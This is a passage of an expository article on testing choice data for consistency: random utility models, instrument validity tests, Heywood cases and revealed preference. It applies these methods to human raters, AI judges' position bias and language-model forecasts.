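A third option can also change the odds between the other two without causing a contradiction. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, and then a near-copy of B is added. The copy takes half of B's supporters and none of A's, so the odds of A over B go from 1 to 2. A random utility model can produce this change. The Boltzmann formula cannot, because it makes the odds between two options independent of the rest of the menu, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

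*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports shifts of this kind in Jev, an AI model that picks from a list of options. On a set of customer queries to a bank, adding a copy of an existing option changed the top choice in 15% of cases, and other additions changed it in 5–6%. When the added option resembled the wrong answer, it took probability from that answer. This is evidence against the Boltzmann formula, but a random utility model would predict much the same.

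### Falmagne's theorem

Block and Marschak showed that no polynomial can be negative under a random utility model, because each one represents a probability. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse. If an analyst has the choice shares for every option in every menu, and no polynomial is negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces all the shares exactly.

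Samuel Fiorini gave a shorter proof in 2004, which Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023) describe and extend in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*. It treats probability as something that flows through a network:

1. Draw a dot for every set of options, from the empty set to the full set, and an arrow from each set to every set with one more option.
2. A route from the empty set to the full set adds the options one at a time. Read it as a ranking from worst to best.
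3. On the arrow that adds x to make the set D, put a flow of K(x, D). Because the shares in every menu add up to 100%, as much flows into each dot along the way as flows out, and the total flow is 1.
4. If no flow is negative, pick any route that has flow on all its arrows, remove as much as the route can carry, and repeat until nothing is left. The amount removed along each route is the probability of that ranking.

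With a negative flow on some arrow, the last step cannot work, since adding up non-negative routes never gives a negative number.

With four or more options, there is often more than one way to split the flow into rankings. Suppose half of people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. Every menu would yield the same shares if half ranked them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Passing the test shows that a population that fits the shares exists, but may not identify it.

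The absence of negative probabilities also doesn't show that any individual is consistent. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) describes diners who all rank frogs' legs last, with half preferring chicken to steak and half preferring steak to chicken. The restaurant would sell the same dishes in the same proportions from every menu if these diners were replaced by others who had no consistent ranking. Half of the new diners would choose chicken over steak but switch to steak whenever frogs' legs were also on the menu, and the other half would do the reverse, so the switches would cancel out. In this example, all the diners can be inconsistent only if the original split is even. If it were 51 to 49, at least 2% of them would have to have a consistent ranking.

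### Missing menus and missing options

K(x, D) depends on the menu D and every larger menu that contains it. If only small menus are missing, the analyst can still compute the remaining polynomials, and their signs determine whether the observed choices are consistent with a random utility model.

Preference datasets usually have the opposite gap, because raters see only pairs. With three or more responses, an analyst can't compute a single polynomial from pairs, and has to ask whether any choice shares for the unseen menus would make all of them non-negative. For the 70% circle, the answer is no. The three rankings that agree with only one preference have these probabilities:

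- C, B, A: 0.3 − P(B; ABC)
- A, C, B: 0.3 − P(C; ABC)
- B, A, C: 0.3 − P(A; ABC)

They add up to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 whatever people would choose from the full menu, so at least one is negative.

The decoy effect, by contrast, disappears when only pairs are compared. In the example with the long and short answers, the three pairs alone fit a random utility model, since the shares around the triangle add up to 1.15. Very different populations can also produce the same pairwise choices. If half of people rank A, B, C and half C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The pairs split the same way if half rank B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though half of this second population puts B on top and nobody in the first does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites related work by Chidambaram and colleagues on training language models, which finds that labels on pairs may not be enough to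 separate groups of raters who differ. This is a reason to collect three-way comparisons.

Even for pairwise data, it becomes harder to tell which choice shares fit a random utility model as the number of options grows. The triangle rule is still necessary, but it is no longer sufficient when there are many options. Kono and colleagues note that mathematicians, psychologists and economists have been looking for a complete list of conditions without redundancies since the 1980s. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, prove that deciding in general whether choice shares fit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their method treats the shares for missing menus as unknowns and searches for values that make all the shares fit.

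Sometimes the analyst knows the menus but can't observe some of the choices. Kono and colleagues give the example of commuters who can walk, drive, or take a bus or train, where ticket revenue reveals only the bus and train shares. It is then no longer enough for the polynomials to be non-negative, and the data must also satisfy conditions that compare polynomials with each other.

Suppose 20% of people take the bus and 10% take the train when all four options are available, and 35% take the bus where there is no train. No mix of rankings can produce these choices, even though the bus polynomial is positive (0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15). Removing the train can only move the 10% who would have taken it, so the other five points would have to come from people who walk or drive when a train is available but take the bus when it isn't. No ranking does that. Kono and colleagues warn that researchers who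 merge all unobserved alternatives into one "outside option", a common practice in economics, can miss some of these conditions.

### Who sees which menu

All these tests compare choices across menus, so they assume the same mix of people faces each menu. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. Half of a delivery app's users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The app adds a second, expensive sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, to the feeds of 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers.

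The original sushi restaurant gets orders from 10% of users who see the short list and 90% of those who see the long list. Every user has a fixed ranking and the new restaurant influenced nobody, but the implied probability is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which looks like an enormous decoy effect. Wang proves that any choice data can arise in this way. If menus depend on preferences, a negative polynomial doesn't count against transitive rankings.

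### Frames, and best-worst choice

*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) extends the test to how options are presented. The menu stays fixed, and what varies is which options carry a frame, such as a "best-seller" label. A frame can only make an option more attractive. The ordinary polynomials have a counterpart for framed options, but unframed options need a second set of conditions.

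In their example, 70% of people choose A when nothing has a label, 45% when only B or only C has one, and 10% when both do. It seems reasonable that A loses customers as its rivals gain labels, but the loss from both labels is too large. Each label alone draws away 25% of people, so both together can draw away at most 50%, yet A loses 60%. The share of people who would leave A if only B had a label and also if only C had one is therefore 25 + 25 − 60, or −10%.

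Another extension concerns raters who mark both the best and the worst option in each menu. Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, defined polynomials for such data and published an incorrect proof that the data fit a random utility model exactly when no polynomial is negative. Jean-Paul Doignon showed in 2023 that this condition is not sufficient for four or more options, and Colonius (2024) acknowledged the error in *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations*.

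The best-worst polynomials can all be positive even when no distribution over rankings fits the data. Suppose there are four options, and in every menu of three or four, all the possible best-worst answers are equally common. In menus of two, people choose each option half the time, except that 60% choose A over B. Every best-worst polynomial is then positive. But naming the best and worst of three options gives a full ranking of them, and the answers from the menu of A, B and C rank A above B half the time. No distribution over rankings can put A above B both 50% and 60% of the time. For a distribution to fit, these two rates must be equal, and positive polynomials don't guarantee that equations like this hold.

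Doignon worked out the complete conditions for four options. The best-worst polynomials don't seem to play an important part in those conditions, according to Mallahi-Karai and Salamat (2026), who settle a related geometrical question in *On the Dimension of the Best-Worst Choice Polytope*. An analyst with best-worst data should therefore search directly for a distribution over rankings instead of relying on the polynomials.

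### Data for a test

A preference-learning project that collects only pairs can check triangles and search for a distribution over rankings, but it can't detect decoys. To use Falmagne's theorem, it has to show raters the same responses to a prompt in menus of different sizes and record which response each rater picks. Three responses need four menus (the three pairs and the full set), four need 11, and ten need 1,013. If raters may decline to choose, declining is one more option, and every menu should include it.

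The project should assign menus to raters at random, for the reason Wang gives. It should also randomise the order of the responses and keep the layout the same, so that position doesn't act as a frame.

The test also needs many judgments of each menu. With 400 per menu, the difference between 40% and 50% in the decoy example has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a true value of −10 points would usually be distinguishable from zero. Covering all four menus for one prompt with three responses takes 1,600 judgments. Polynomials for larger sets are noisier because each combines more shares. With ten responses, the probability that a given response comes last combines 512 shares. A few prompts with three or four responses each, judged many times, would make a better test than a large dataset with one judgment per pair.

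A design with fewer menus swaps one option for another. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) compares the menus A, B, C and A, B, D to see whether an AI evaluator reverses its order of A and B. Two such menus aren't enough to compute a polynomial, but they provide one check. Choosing A from the first menu requires ranking A above B, and choosing B from the second requires the opposite, so the shares of these two choices can't add up to more than 100%. Adding the menu of all four responses would let the analyst compute some of the polynomials too.

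Language models can supply judgments on a scale that human raters can't. Chang and colleagues asked two of them, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to choose from menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. The 8,807 menus consisted of every pair and triple and 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model chose from each menu 2,000 times, with the items in random order, making about 17.6 million choices per model.

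They then found the closest shares that any random utility model could produce, and resampled the data 10,000 times to judge whether the remaining gap could be due to chance. The calculation took about two minutes per model on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The test rejected the random utility model for both systems, which means that no mixture of fixed rankings explains how either system chose between watches. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

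## Negative densities and negative variances in causal models

Under a random utility model, an analyst finds the share of people with a hidden ranking by subtracting one observed share from another. In causal inference, analysts use the same subtraction to find the share of people who would respond in a given way to the offer of a treatment, which is also hidden. A negative result here refutes assumptions about cause and effect.

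### A lottery as an instrument

In 2008 Oregon could not afford to extend Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone it wanted to cover, so it held a lottery for the right to apply. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) uses this lottery as its main example.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether insurance makes people see a doctor more often. Comparing insured people with uninsured people would be misleading, because people who expect to be ill have more reason to enrol. The lottery helps because its winners were chosen at random. An instrument is a variable assumed to affect the outcome only through the treatment and to share no causes with the outcome. Here, winning the lottery is the instrument, enrolling in Medicaid is the treatment, and visits to the doctor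 are the outcome.

Either assumption could be false. Winners might book a check-up because the letter reminded them about their health, even if they never enrol. And the lottery was random only among households of the same size, so researchers have to account for household size.

Researchers estimate the effect of insurance by dividing the effect of winning the lottery on visits by its effect on enrolment. If winners average 0.3 more visits than losers and are 30 percentage points more likely to enrol, the estimate is one extra visit per person who enrols because of the lottery. Słoczyński and colleagues get about the same estimate for visits over six months in the real survey.

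### Pearl's inequality

Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, showed that data can sometimes refute the assumptions that make a variable a valid instrument. Economists had long believed these assumptions were untestable because they involve unmeasured causes.

To keep the example simple, count only whether a person sees a doctor at all, and consider two statements about a woman called Maria:

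- If Maria lost the lottery, she would stay uninsured and would not see a doctor.
- If Maria won the lottery, she would stay uninsured and would see a doctor.

If the lottery affects visits only through insurance, these statements can't both be true. Maria is uninsured in both cases, so the lottery result can't change whether she sees a doctor. At most one of the statements is true of each person, so the shares of people who fit each one add up to at most 100%.

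Nobody can see both of Maria's possible futures, but random assignment makes the two shares observable. Losers are a random sample of all entrants, so the share of losers who stay uninsured and see no doctor estimates the share of everybody who would do so after losing. The same goes for winners. This gives one form of Pearl's inequality:

P(uninsured, no visit | lost) + P(uninsured, visit | won) ≤ 1

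The vertical bar means "among those who". Swapping "visit" with "no visit", or "uninsured" with "insured", gives three more inequalities.

Suppose that 60% of losers stay uninsured and see no doctor, while 50% of winners stay uninsured and do see one. Because 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, at least 10% of people would have to stay uninsured whether they win or lose, yet see a doctor only if they win, which the assumptions rule out. Pearl compares the result to Bell's inequality in quantum physics, which also limits the correlations that hidden common causes can produce.

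If the lottery was properly random, the false assumption must be that winning affects doctor visits only through insurance. Wang, Robins and Richardson (2016), in *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model*, explain that the excess over 1 is then the smallest direct effect winning could have. In this example, winning would raise the share of people who see a doctor by at least ten points even if nobody had insurance. Pearl notes that in a drug trial where a convincing placebo rules out any direct effect of assignment, a violation would instead point to faulty assignment.

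Many instruments aren't randomly assigned, which makes a violation harder to interpret. Wang, Robins and Richardson tested whether living near a four-year college is a valid instrument for the effect of education on wages, using data on 3,010 young men. When they compared men with the same work experience, the data violated the inequalities (p = 0.010 for the clearest violation). Either a nearby college raises wages in some way other than through education, or families near colleges differ in ways that affect wages. The violation disappeared when they also accounted for race and region, but this divided the men into 819 subgroups averaging fewer than four men each, so the test had little chance of detecting a violation.

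*Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates* (Carr and Kitagawa, 2023) avoids such small groups by assuming that background characteristics affect outcomes linearly, which makes it possible to subtract their influence first. The paper applies the test to three well-known instruments and rejects the validity of one. Because of the linearity assumption, a rejection may also mean that the influence isn't linear.

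Pearl's inequality detects only severe violations. The sum in the example can exceed 1 only if the uninsured share of lottery losers and the uninsured share of winners add up to more than 1, which requires many people to be uninsured whether they win or lose. If the treatment varies continuously, as hours of tutoring do, the test may not detect any violation. Pearl shows that when the instrument, treatment and outcome all follow normal distributions, some model with a valid instrument always fits.

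### Compliers and negative densities

An extra assumption makes a much sharper test possible. Economists sort people into four types by what they would do after each lottery result:

| Type | After winning | After losing |
|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | enrol | enrol |
| Compliers | enrol | don't enrol |
| Never-takers | don't enrol | don't enrol |
| Defiers | don't enrol | enrol |

Compliers are the people whose treatment follows the instrument. (Losers can enrol if they qualify for Medicaid by another route.) The extra assumption, monotonicity, is that there are no defiers.

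No one can tell whether a particular insured winner is an always-taker or a complier. But without defiers, every insured loser is an always-taker. An analyst can therefore find out how many compliers have a given outcome when insured:

1. Among winners, the people who are insured and made four visits are always-takers and compliers.
2. Among losers, the people who are insured and made four visits are always-takers only.
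3. Always-takers are equally common among winners and losers, because the lottery was random. They also make the same number of visits in both groups, because winning affects visits only through insurance.
4. Subtracting the losers' share from the winners' share leaves the compliers who make four visits when insured.

The same subtraction works for every number of visits. For a continuous outcome such as income, it gives a density, a curve where the area under it over any range is the share of people in that range. Neither a share nor a density can be negative.

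Suppose everybody makes zero, one or four visits. Each figure in the table is a percentage of all winners or all losers, whether insured or not.

| Visits | Winners who are insured | Losers who are insured | Implied compliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 15% | −5% |
| All | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The 20% share of compliers in the last line is reasonable, since winning raises enrolment by 20 points. But the share of compliers who make four visits is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, and the implied average for insured compliers is −0.25 visits.

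The usual estimate can hide this negative average. If the uninsured groups imply that compliers average 0.55 visits without insurance, the standard formula gives an effect of −0.25 − 0.55 = −0.8. That effect is impossible because people who average 0.55 visits can't make 0.8 fewer, but a researcher who sees only the −0.8 might well believe it, perhaps because insurance could keep people healthier.

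If the lottery was random, at least 5% of people would both be insured and make four visits if they lost, but not if they won. Some of them may be defiers, who would be uninsured if they won. The rest would be insured either way but make a different number of visits if they won, so winning must affect them directly. The table alone can't separate these explanations. A population with 25% always-takers, 25% compliers and 5% defiers could produce the table without any direct effect. The same figures also satisfy Pearl's original inequality, which allows defiers.

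### The tests of Kitagawa and of Huber and Mellace

Kitagawa (2015), in *A Test for Instrument Validity*, turned the condition on complier densities into a statistical test. For both treated and untreated people, it searches all ranges of the outcome for the most negative difference relative to its sampling error, so an analyst doesn't have to decide in advance how to group incomes or visits. Because this search will often find a negative value by chance, the test uses resampling to estimate how negative the worst range would be if the instrument were valid.

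Huber and Mellace (2015), in *Testing instrument validity for LATE identification based on inequality moment constraints*, compare averages instead. In the example, insured losers are all always-takers, so always-takers average 2.33 visits. Always-takers also make up 60% of the insured winners (30 points out of 50). Nobody knows which 60%, but their average must lie between 0.5, the average for the 60% with the fewest visits, and 2.0, the average for the 60% with the most. Since 2.33 is outside this range, the instrument fails.

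A test of averages can miss contradictions that a test of densities detects. If 14% of losers were insured with no visits, 4% with one and 12% with four, always-takers would average 1.73 visits, which is inside the range, but the complier share at four visits would be −2%. However, the test of averages needs weaker assumptions. It allows the instrument to change the spread of outcomes as long as the average for each type stays the same, so a rejection rules out more models.

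Huber and Mellace also describe a design that narrows down the cause. If losers cannot enrol, there are no always-takers or defiers. Monotonicity then holds by design, and if the lottery was random, a violation among the never-takers must mean that winning affects them directly.

### Why a pass never validates an instrument

Kitagawa's condition is the strongest possible. Kitagawa proves in the supplement to the 2015 paper that if no complier density is negative, some population with a valid instrument and no defiers would produce exactly the observed data.

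The supplement also proves a kind of converse, that data which pass are always compatible with an invalid instrument too. Suppose someone rigs the lottery so that only always-takers and never-takers win, and only compliers and defiers lose. Each observed group then contains a single type:

| Observed group | Type |
|---|---|
| Insured winners | always-takers |
| Uninsured winners | never-takers |
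| Insured losers | defiers |
| Uninsured losers | compliers |

The analyst can assign each type whatever outcomes were observed in its group, so this story fits any data. In Liao's terms, the validity of an instrument is refutable but not confirmable. A researcher who watched the draw can rule out the rigged lottery, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

A random draw doesn't rule out a direct effect, and the test may be unable to detect one. If every winner enrolled and no loser did, step 4 would subtract zero each time and no share could be negative. Winning could then have a large direct effect on visits, and the model would still pass the test. Słoczyński and colleagues warn that a pass means especially little when the instrument strongly affects the treatment.

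They ran these tests on three published studies. The Oregon lottery passed easily (p close to 1), as did an instrument for participation in US retirement plans. An instrument based on 331,971 arrests in Philadelphia failed, with p = 0.0001 on the test of complier densities. It compared defendants whose bail hearing came before the most lenient judge with other defendants. Monotonicity here requires the lenient judge to release everyone whom another judge would release, but judges who are lenient overall may still be strict about certain offences. The standard estimate was that pretrial detention adds 666 days to a sentence, but estimators that allow some groups of defendants to respond in the opposite direction gave an increase of 51 to 56 days.

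Researchers still rarely use such tests. More often, they check for associations that should not exist if the instrument is valid. Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2025) call these checks negative control tests in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*.

### Heywood cases

Factor models produce a different impossible number, a negative variance. A factor model explains several measurements by a hidden trait plus separate errors. Suppose raters score many AI answers for accuracy, clarity and overall quality, and an analyst assumes that one trait, "goodness", lies behind all three:

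score = λ × goodness + error

If the analyst rescales the scores and goodness to have a variance of 1, then λ² is the part of a score's variance that comes from goodness, and 1 − λ² is the error variance. The errors are independent, so the correlation between two scores is the product of their λs. It follows that:

λ² for overall quality = r(overall, accuracy) × r(overall, clarity) / r(accuracy, clarity)

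where r is the correlation between two scores. If overall quality has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other scores, and these have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, then λ² = 0.64/0.5 = 1.28. The error variance is 1 − 1.28 = −0.28. A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative.

Statisticians call this a Heywood case, after a 1931 paper by Heywood. The correlations themselves are possible. They would arise if raters based overall quality on accuracy and clarity separately, giving equal weight to each and adding some error. The overall score would then depend on two traits, so the one-trait model would have the wrong structure and would give −0.28 even with unlimited data.

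Sampling error can also produce a Heywood case. If the true error variance is 0.05, a small sample may easily give an estimate below zero. *Maximum Softly Penalized Likelihood in Factor Analysis* lists other known causes, including outliers and missing data.

Kolenikov and Bollen (2012), in *Testing Negative Error Variances*, separate structural causes from sampling error by testing whether the estimate is further below zero than chance would explain. The simplest version divides the estimate by its standard error, but the usual formula for the standard error assumes that the model is correct, which is what's in doubt. Resampling and the "sandwich" formula, which takes the amount of random variation from the data, don't rely on this assumption, and both did better in the paper's simulations. A test based on how much worse the model fits with the variance fixed at zero also did well.

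*Momentary PERMA*, a study of a questionnaire on well-being in daily life, shows why the size of the negative number isn't enough. The study found three negative variances:

| Estimated variance | p-value |
|---|---|
| −1.729 | 0.076 |
| −0.756 | 0.017 |
| −0.174 | 0.670 |

The most negative estimate is compatible with chance at the usual 5% level, but a less negative one is not. The less negative estimate is still a borderline result, because correcting for three tests would raise its p-value to about 0.05.

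Counting Heywood cases is a poor way to judge how wrong a model is. In *Improper Solutions in Structural Equation Models*, Chen, Bollen and colleagues (2001) simulated data and fitted models that left out some of the real links between traits and measurements. The more links they left out, the fewer zero or negative variances they got. A later simulation, *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?*, fitted 200,000 models and found Heywood cases in 4.4% of them, about equally often whether or not the model was misspecified. They appeared mainly in samples of about 100 people and where the hidden traits only weakly affected the measurements.

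A wrong model can avoid a negative variance. In the example with AI answers, suppose raters still base overall quality on accuracy and clarity separately, but with more random error, so that both 0.8 correlations fall to 0.6. Then λ² = 0.36/0.5 = 0.72 and the error variance is 0.28. The one-trait model is as wrong as before, but it reproduces all three correlations exactly.

*Heywood cases in unidimensional factor models and item response models* (2021) reports that, with yes-or-no answers, the same Heywood case appears as a negative variance in one version of the model, a failure to converge in another, and an extreme estimate in a third. An analyst who sees a fit fail for no obvious reason could refit the model in the version that permits negative variances.

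### Raters and presentation order

Human feedback suits these tests because raters have hidden types and a developer can randomise the order of the responses. Raters choosing between answers A and B fall into four types that match those in the lottery. Some choose A in either order, some choose B in either order, some choose whichever comes first, and some choose whichever comes second. If "A comes first" is the instrument and "chooses A" is the treatment, raters who choose whichever comes first are compliers and those who choose whichever comes second are defiers.

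People may remember a pair they have already judged, but a developer can show an AI judge both orders in separate sessions and observe its type directly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in many languages, found that they chose the first answer in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in both orders in 4.2%. If each comparison had appeared in only one random order, an analyst could have estimated only the difference, about 10.8 points (ignoring ties). An analyst who assumed no defiers would then have underestimated the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the first answer in both orders by more than a quarter.

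The direction also varies between judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second answer more than 60% of the time when the order was random. Monotonicity is therefore a risky assumption for a mixed group of AI judges, and it isn't guaranteed for human raters either.

A developer can also use answer order to test an explanation of why order matters. Kwon and Roth (2024) show in *Testing Mechanisms* that the tests for instruments can check whether a randomised treatment works only through a particular intermediate step. Suppose the developer believes that order matters only because tired raters don't finish the second answer, and the interface records who reads A to the end. If the developer is right, and nobody reads an answer less thoroughly because it comes first, then the share of all raters who both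 finish A and prefer it should be at least as high when A comes first as when it comes second.

If the shares are 30% when A comes first and 38% when it comes second, the implied share of compliers who prefer A is −8%. So at least 8% of raters either finish A only when it comes second, or finish it in both orders but prefer it only when it comes second, perhaps because they remember it better. In the latter case, shorter answers might not remove the order effect.

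*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a rater's labels change with the conditions of the work. A tired rater may both read less and choose differently, which would make reading appear to affect preferences even if it didn't. Randomising the order prevents this serious problem from causing a violation, because a random order is unrelated to tiredness.

When raters can choose from more than two answers, their choices alone provide a separate check. Miranda (2026), in *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*, links assumptions such as monotonicity to random utility models. Suppose moving A to the top of a list never makes raters less inclined to open it. If the order is random and the share who open A falls when it is moved to the top, that assumption is wrong, whether or not order also affects raters'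 preferences in some other way. If the contradiction appears only when the analyst adds those preferences, either that assumption or the assumption that order has no other effect on preferences may be wrong.

A brief literature search in late 2026 found no study that applies Pearl's inequality or the complier tests to human preference data. Related work studies differences between raters in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that raters differ in expertise, attention and consistency as well as in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how inconsistent raters were in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The mix of rater types can therefore decide the result, but measuring inconsistency doesn't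 show whether it came from order effects, tiredness or the lack of a real opinion.

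## Revealed-preference tests of consistent choice

The tests for random utility and for instruments compare shares of people, so they need many judgments of the same options. Economists have an older test that needs only a single person's choices under several different budgets, and the person can make each choice just once.

### What a purchase reveals

Suppose Priya spends $10 a week on apples and bread. In the first week an apple costs $2 and a loaf costs $1, and she buys four apples and two loaves. Two apples and four loaves would have cost only $8, leaving $2 for more food. So if she buys what she most wants, and prefers more food to less, she strictly prefers her own basket. By the same reasoning, she strictly prefers it to every basket that would have cost less than $10.

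In the second week the prices swap, so an apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $2. Priya spends her $10 on two apples and four loaves. The first week's basket would now have cost $8, so this time she strictly prefers the second basket, and no fixed preference explains both weeks.

Longer chains of purchases can produce the same contradiction. Basket x is directly revealed preferred to basket y if the person bought x when y cost no more. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain of such comparisons, the person never buys y when x costs strictly less. GARP therefore rules out any cycle in which at least one alternative cost less than the basket bought. It allows a cycle in which every alternative cost the same as the basket bought, because the person may be indifferent.

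With only two goods, comparing purchases in pairs is enough to find any violation, as Crawford and Tian (2026) note in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*. With three or more goods, a longer cycle of purchases can be inconsistent even if every pair is consistent.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is sufficient as well as necessary. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the theorem as a list of equivalent statements about a finite set of purchases. Three of them are:

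- Some utility function that rises with the amount of every good explains all the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u and positive numbers λ, one of each per purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t)

Here u(t) is the utility of basket t, and λ(t) is the value of an extra dollar when the person bought it. Another basket can be better than the one the person bought by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost.

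In Priya's case, the inequalities are u(2) − u(1) ≤ −2λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

The theorem needs the assumption that more is better. Without it, a utility function that gives every basket the same value would explain any purchases. A finite set of purchases also can't refute the textbook assumptions that utility is continuous and concave, because if any increasing utility function fits the purchases, a continuous and concave one does too.

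An analyst can check GARP by searching for cycles:

1. For every pair of purchases, record whether one basket beats the other directly.
2. Take each basket k in turn. Wherever x beats k and k beats y, record that x beats y.
3. Look for a pair where x beats y but the person bought y when x cost strictly less.

This is Warshall's algorithm, which takes about a million steps for 100 purchases. The alternative is to give the inequalities to a linear-programming solver, about 10,000 of them in 200 unknowns for the same number of purchases. If a solution exists, the solution also supplies a utility function.

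### From a verdict to a degree

One small mistake is enough to violate GARP, so economists usually report how serious the violations are. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To compute it, the analyst shrinks every budget to a fraction e of what the person spent and counts a basket as affordable only if it fits the smaller budget. The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear.

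Each week, Priya bought a basket that cost $10 when the other cost $8. If e is 0.9, each budget shrinks to $9. The other basket still costs less than that, so the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, each budget shrinks to $8, which is exactly what the other basket costs. GARP allows this, so Priya's index is 0.8.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the number in terms of spending. Suppose Priya's utility is the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b, where a is the number of apples and b the number of loaves. Both baskets give her a utility of 8. She could have reached that utility for $8 each week, saving 20%, by buying each week the basket she bought in the other. Under any other utility function that increases with both goods, she could have saved at least 20% in at least one of the weeks.

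A person with an index of 0.8 can waste more than 20% of their income, although many researchers loosely describe the index as meaning that 20% was wasted. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) shows this with an example. In a version of it, a shopper spends $10 on each of two baskets, bought at different prices. The first basket would have cost $8 at the second's prices, and the second would have cost $5 at the first's prices. The index is again 0.8, because removing the weaker comparison is enough to break the cycle. But the shopper would have saved $7 out of $20, or 35%, by buying each basket at the other's prices, whereas Priya would have saved 20%.

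Echenique accepts Polisson and Quah's wording but also objects to ranking people by the index. Two shoppers might each switch between the same two opposite sets of tastes, one acting on the same set in nine periods out of ten and the other alternating. Both would score 0.8, because the index depends only on how hard the worst cycle is to break. An analyst could distinguish them by counting how many purchases must be dropped to remove every cycle, which is one for the first shopper and five for the second.

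### How much a pass proves

Some people pass a revealed-preference test because their budgets gave them little chance to fail it. Suppose prices stay the same while a person's income doubles. Whatever the person buys in the second year costs more than the whole first-year budget, so the first year's choice doesn't show that they preferred one basket to the other, and the two choices cannot form a cycle. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, point to this weakness in annual household data, where incomes grow and relative prices change little. A violation requires budgets that cross, meaning that each makes some baskets affordable that the other does not.

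Researchers usually judge a test's power, its ability to catch inconsistent choices, by simulating people who choose at random. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to Becker in 1962 and its use as a measure of power to Bronars in 1987. Priya's choices on her two budgets would be inconsistent only if she spent more than two thirds of her money on the more expensive good each week. If random shoppers spread their choices evenly along each budget, one third would do this in a given week and one ninth in both. The other 89% would pass, so passing on these two budgets is weak evidence of consistent choice.

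A test becomes harder to pass with more budgets and easier with more goods. In Crawford and Tian's example with two budgets, about 82% of possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that for a fixed number of budgets, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added, provided that relative prices stay within limits and keep varying. Every cycle requires at least one basket weighted heavily towards particular goods, and random spending across hundreds of goods rarely produces one. Data on supermarket purchases of many goods may therefore provide a weaker test than a laboratory experiment with two goods.

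*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) compared the choices of GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, with those of human subjects and simulated random choosers. The model divided budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than the human subjects' average. The random choosers failed the consistency test 99.9% of the time, so the test was demanding enough to rule out random choice.

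The researchers then made artificial subjects by mixing choices from different real ones. Mixtures of human choices violated GARP 95–100% of the time, but mixtures of GPT-3.5's choices did so only 8–26% of the time, probably because the model's runs resembled one another and mixing them created few conflicts. Even the crude rule of always spending half the money on each good would satisfy GARP, because it maximizes a simple utility function, a × b, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods.

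### Scoring language models without labels

Stated probabilities can be inconsistent with each other, much as purchases can. Each stated probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at those prices that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability distribution gives all the stated probabilities. Statisticians call such probabilities coherent.

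Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example in which a language model forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation:

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, so the model assigned about 3.3% to a return that lies between −1 and 1 but in neither half of that range. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each half and sell a third of a ticket on the whole range. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps a third of the gap, about 0.011.

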